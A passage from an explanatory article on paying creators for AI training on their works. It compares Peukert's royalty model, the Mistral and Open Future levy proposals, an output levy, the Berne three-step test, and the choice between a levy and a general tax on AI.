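Free use with an opt-out, roughly the EU's present rule, ranks last because it shrinks the stock of available works and does not fund new ones. Peukert stresses that the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice.

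The last column should worry creators who hope for a statutory licence, because they would receive about $2.2 billion but keep only $3 million after paying to make the extra works. The $32.2 billion under voluntary licences is hardly a realistic alternative, though. Creators would take more than 95 percent of AI sales, leaving AI companies with $1.3 billion, and developers have signed no deal close to that.

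### Why users would pay most of the royalty

Peukert calls the best royalty modest, but the $2.2 billion for creators and $2.3 billion for AI companies imply that it takes about half of all sales. He assumes fierce competition between AI companies, with his measure of competition, *κ*, at 0.988 on a scale from 0 to 1. Margins in his model are therefore so thin that companies have to pass nearly all of the royalty on to users.

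In the model, a royalty multiplies the price by 1/(1 − *κr*). If a service costs $10 without a royalty, a 50 percent royalty raises its price to $19.76. Creators' societies get half of that, and the company keeps $9.88, 12 cents less than before. About 1 percent of users leave. Those who stay pay more but get AI that has learned from newer works.

With weaker competition, companies bear more of the cost. If *κ* were 0.5, the price of the $10 service would rise to $13.33 and the company would keep $6.67, but a third of its users would leave. In standard economic theory, a monopolist with no running costs wouldn't raise its price, because the price that maximizes its revenue also maximizes what it keeps after the royalty. Peukert's claim that consumers would pay therefore depends on his view of competition in the AI market, which European regulators would need to check.

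Mistral's proposed levy of 1.5 percent would make little difference to users. With nearly all of the cost passed on, a €20 monthly subscription would become €20.30. But on the $4.5 billion of sales in Peukert's example, the levy would raise only $68 million, about 3 percent of the $2.2 billion he thinks creators need. He warns that setting a royalty too low does more harm than setting it slightly too high.

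The percentage depends on how much AI companies earn. Peukert calibrated the model to revenue of about $2.25 billion before any royalty. If sales were ten times those in his example and creators still needed $2.2 billion, a royalty of about 5 percent would be enough.

### Assumptions that could change the ranking

Most of the advantage over free use comes from having more new works, which make AI more valuable to users. With Peukert's default settings, a 21 percent fall in new works reduces what users would pay for AI by 11 percent. The total benefit falls by 21 percent, because fewer people use the AI and each gets less from it. With his other settings unchanged, free use would be better only if the same fall in new works reduced what users would pay by less than about 1.4 percent. That could be true of landscape photographs but not of news, and Peukert acknowledges that it is hard to measure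 how much new works matter.

Peukert's model also assumes that gaps in coverage greatly reduce AI's value. He sets γ at 2.88, so losing half of all works would destroy 86 percent of that value. In the earlier example of 100 million similar pictures, the developer lost less than 4 percent when half were removed. The actual loss depends on which works disappear. A model will hardly get worse if it loses every second lighthouse picture, but it will if it loses all the pictures of beetles. Peukert bases his figure on how unevenly the works in LAION's dataset cover different subjects. Yet he also cites strong evidence that each addition to a dataset helps less than the last, and with a lower γ the opt-out would look much less harmful.

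The estimate of what creators need is weaker still. Peukert takes one study's estimate of the fixed cost of producing a song in 2011, $1.14, and adjusts it for inflation to $1.64. He multiplies this by a number of new works derived from users' willingness to pay rather than from a count of real works. The resulting $2.2 billion is useful for showing how the model behaves, but a regulator couldn't use it to set a royalty.

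The pool also pays only for works that nobody would make without it. Collecting societies cannot identify those works, because illustrators who would have drawn anyway will also claim a share. If every new work earned the same payment, Peukert's cost figures imply a pool of about $10 billion, nearly five times as large.

Peukert acknowledges that high overhead or weak competition could also make a near-zero royalty the best choice. His figures imply an overhead of about a tenth. That is close to what Stim spends, but Stim already knows its members. A fund that had to find millions of bloggers would spend much more.

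### From a levy to one creator's payment

The table shows how much one person might receive from Open Future's fund if AI companies earned €20 billion a year from selling model access in the EU. The €20 billion figure and the shares are invented, and the levy rate is the top of Mistral's range.

| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| Levy of 1.5 percent | €300 million |
| Administration takes 10 percent | €270 million |
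| Libraries and other institutions take 30 percent | €189 million |
| Publishers and other companies take half | €94.5 million |
| Equal share for each of 8 million people | €11.81 |

The 8 million are the people who work in the EU's cultural and creative sector, according to the European Parliament's committee. The number of claimants could be much lower, because some of these people sell tickets or keep accounts, or much higher, because many people who post work online have jobs outside the sector. The next table shows how the annual payment changes with the rate and the number of claimants.

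| Levy rate | 8 million people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | €7.88 | €63 |
| 1.5 percent | €11.81 | €94.50 |
| 5 percent | €39.38 | €315 |
| 50 percent | €393.75 | €3,150 |

To give each of the 8 million €1,000 a year, the levy would have to raise €25.4 billion, more than the companies' entire assumed revenue.

Mistral's fund would give larger sums to fewer recipients. If it awarded the €270 million as grants of €10,000, it could support 27,000 projects a year, or about one for every 300 people in the sector. Each grant could pay for months of work, so it would do more for new art than a payment of €11.81. But the other 299 of every 300 people would receive nothing for the use of their work, and someone would have to choose the recipients. Experienced applicants, such as film companies, would probably do better than an illustrator applying for the first time.

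### The three-step test and the right to refuse

A levy that replaces permission must comply with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The treaty allows exceptions to an author's right to control copying only if they pass a three-step test, which EU law repeats. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

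The first step of copyright law's three-step test, which limits exceptions to "certain special cases", is a problem because commercial training on everything public is unusually broad for a special case. Supporters could answer that the purpose is narrow even though the number of works is enormous. The existing exception for text and data mining covers just as many works, but owners can opt out of it.

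The second step is harder to pass where owners already sell training licences. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year to use Reddit's public pages. Under Open Future's plan, Google would no longer need Reddit's permission to train on them, although it might still pay for faster access or for retrieval. A court could well decide that this conflicts with a normal way of earning money from the material. The conflict is weaker for an illustrator's open portfolio, since no developer was going to buy a licence for it, and for paywalled work, which the plan leaves out.

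Payment helps mainly with the third step of the test. The report of the 1967 conference that added the test gives the example of companies making many photocopies, which might be acceptable if the author received fair payment. But payment doesn't resolve a conflict with normal exploitation. A levy is therefore easiest to defend for works that have no licensing market, which are mostly by small creators.

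Even a lawful levy would take away creators' right to refuse AI training on their work, which some value more than a payment of €11.81. That right has protected few creators so far, because most don't use the opt-out and crawlers can ignore it. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* favours replacing the right to refuse with a right to payment that nobody can sign away. This would give European developers the same easy access to training data as their foreign rivals.

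Peukert defends taking away owners' choice to withdraw their works, arguing that those who withdraw don't consider the harm to everyone who uses AI. Like the Indian committee, he also fears biased models, which is a better reason to deny that choice to the owner of a large newspaper archive in a language with few speakers than to a single painter. A levy could let individuals withdraw, as the Cyril Shroff Centre suggested for India's royalty.

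### Charging for AI output

In *Win-Win* (2025), the University of Amsterdam copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposes removing copyright obstacles to training and paying authors through a levy on companies that offer AI systems whose output can replace human work. Novelists may lose sales to AI-written novels, but not to the copying of their books for training. Charging companies when they offer a system also spares start-ups that are still training their first model and have nothing to sell.

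Senftleben's output levy would cover a different group of companies from Open Future's levy. A developer that trained an image generator entirely on public domain pictures might still have to pay into Open Future's fund, because those pictures are publicly available, while one that used only private archives would owe nothing. Both developers would owe Senftleben's levy if their generators' pictures replaced illustrators' work. The developer of a weather prediction model would not owe it, whatever text it had used for training.

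It is hard to decide which AI output competes with human work. A chatbot may replace a copywriter when it writes a shop's product descriptions, but it replaces nobody when it tidies up an email. The levy could apply to whole systems, such as image generators, but general chatbots do both kinds of work. If only a fifth of the assumed €20 billion came from competing uses, the levy would have to be 7.5 percent to raise the same €300 million.

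Germany wants AI companies to pay for texts, music and videos that compete with creators' work, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that owners who allow training would be paid through collecting societies, while those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. The German government hasn't yet defined direct competition or said how to calculate the fee. Large publishers would have good reason to opt out, which would leave the collective payments mainly to owners without a better option.

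### Getting the money past publishers

A levy that paid only rightsholders would often pay publishers instead of authors, as many licensing deals do. Peukert reviews studies that find that publishers and other intermediaries take a large share of copyright income, and that all but a few star artists receive little.

Open Future proposes three protections for creators' payments. Creators could not sign away their claim to payment, so a magazine couldn't require them to do so in a contract. Only collecting societies could collect the money, which would spare a freelancer from claiming against her own client. Authors and performers would also have a guaranteed share.

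EU law shows why the guaranteed share needs careful wording. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled against a Belgian system that gave publishers half of the photocopying levies without ensuring that authors benefited. In 2019 the EU changed the law to let countries give publishers a share of such payments again. If a guarantee leaves the percentage to national governments, the guaranteed share could shrink in the same way.

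Publishers could also recover some of the levy money by lowering fees. If a magazine knows that its photographers receive €12 a year from the levy, it can offer slightly less for the next commission. The reduction would be too small to notice at €12, but if the payment were several hundred euros, how much of it photographers kept would depend as much on their bargaining position as on the law.

Sending the money to social and cultural funds avoids part of this problem, because a collecting society could use a levy to support working journalists or illustrators regardless of who owns their past work. But the people who run the fund would decide who counts as a journalist, and a blogger with a small local readership might not qualify.

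### A levy or a general tax on AI

Governments could also tax AI companies and spend the money as they liked. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), a British proposal, distinguishes its levy from such a tax. Companies would have to pay the levy as a condition of training on creative works, and the money would sustain the industries that make them.

A tax would be simpler because nobody would have to identify works or owners, and the three-step test wouldn't apply if copyright law stayed as it was. A translator who had lost her clients to chatbots could receive support even if no developer had copied her translations. But she would compete with hospitals and schools for the money, and a later government could cut the support without changing the tax. Creators would also keep any claims they have against developers, so companies would pay without gaining the legal certainty that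 Mensch wants.

A tax on profits would raise nothing from developers that lose money, however large their sales. Those developers would still owe a tax on revenue, which would increase prices in much the same way as a levy.

The choice of legal form also affects whether the EU could adopt the scheme. EU tax laws generally need the agreement of all 27 governments, so one country that hosts large technology companies could block them. Copyright laws need only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Open Future's fund could reasonably count as copyright law because it gives creators a right to payment for the use of their works. Mistral's fund gives creators no right to payment and spends the money on culture in general, so an opposing government could more easily argue that it is a tax.
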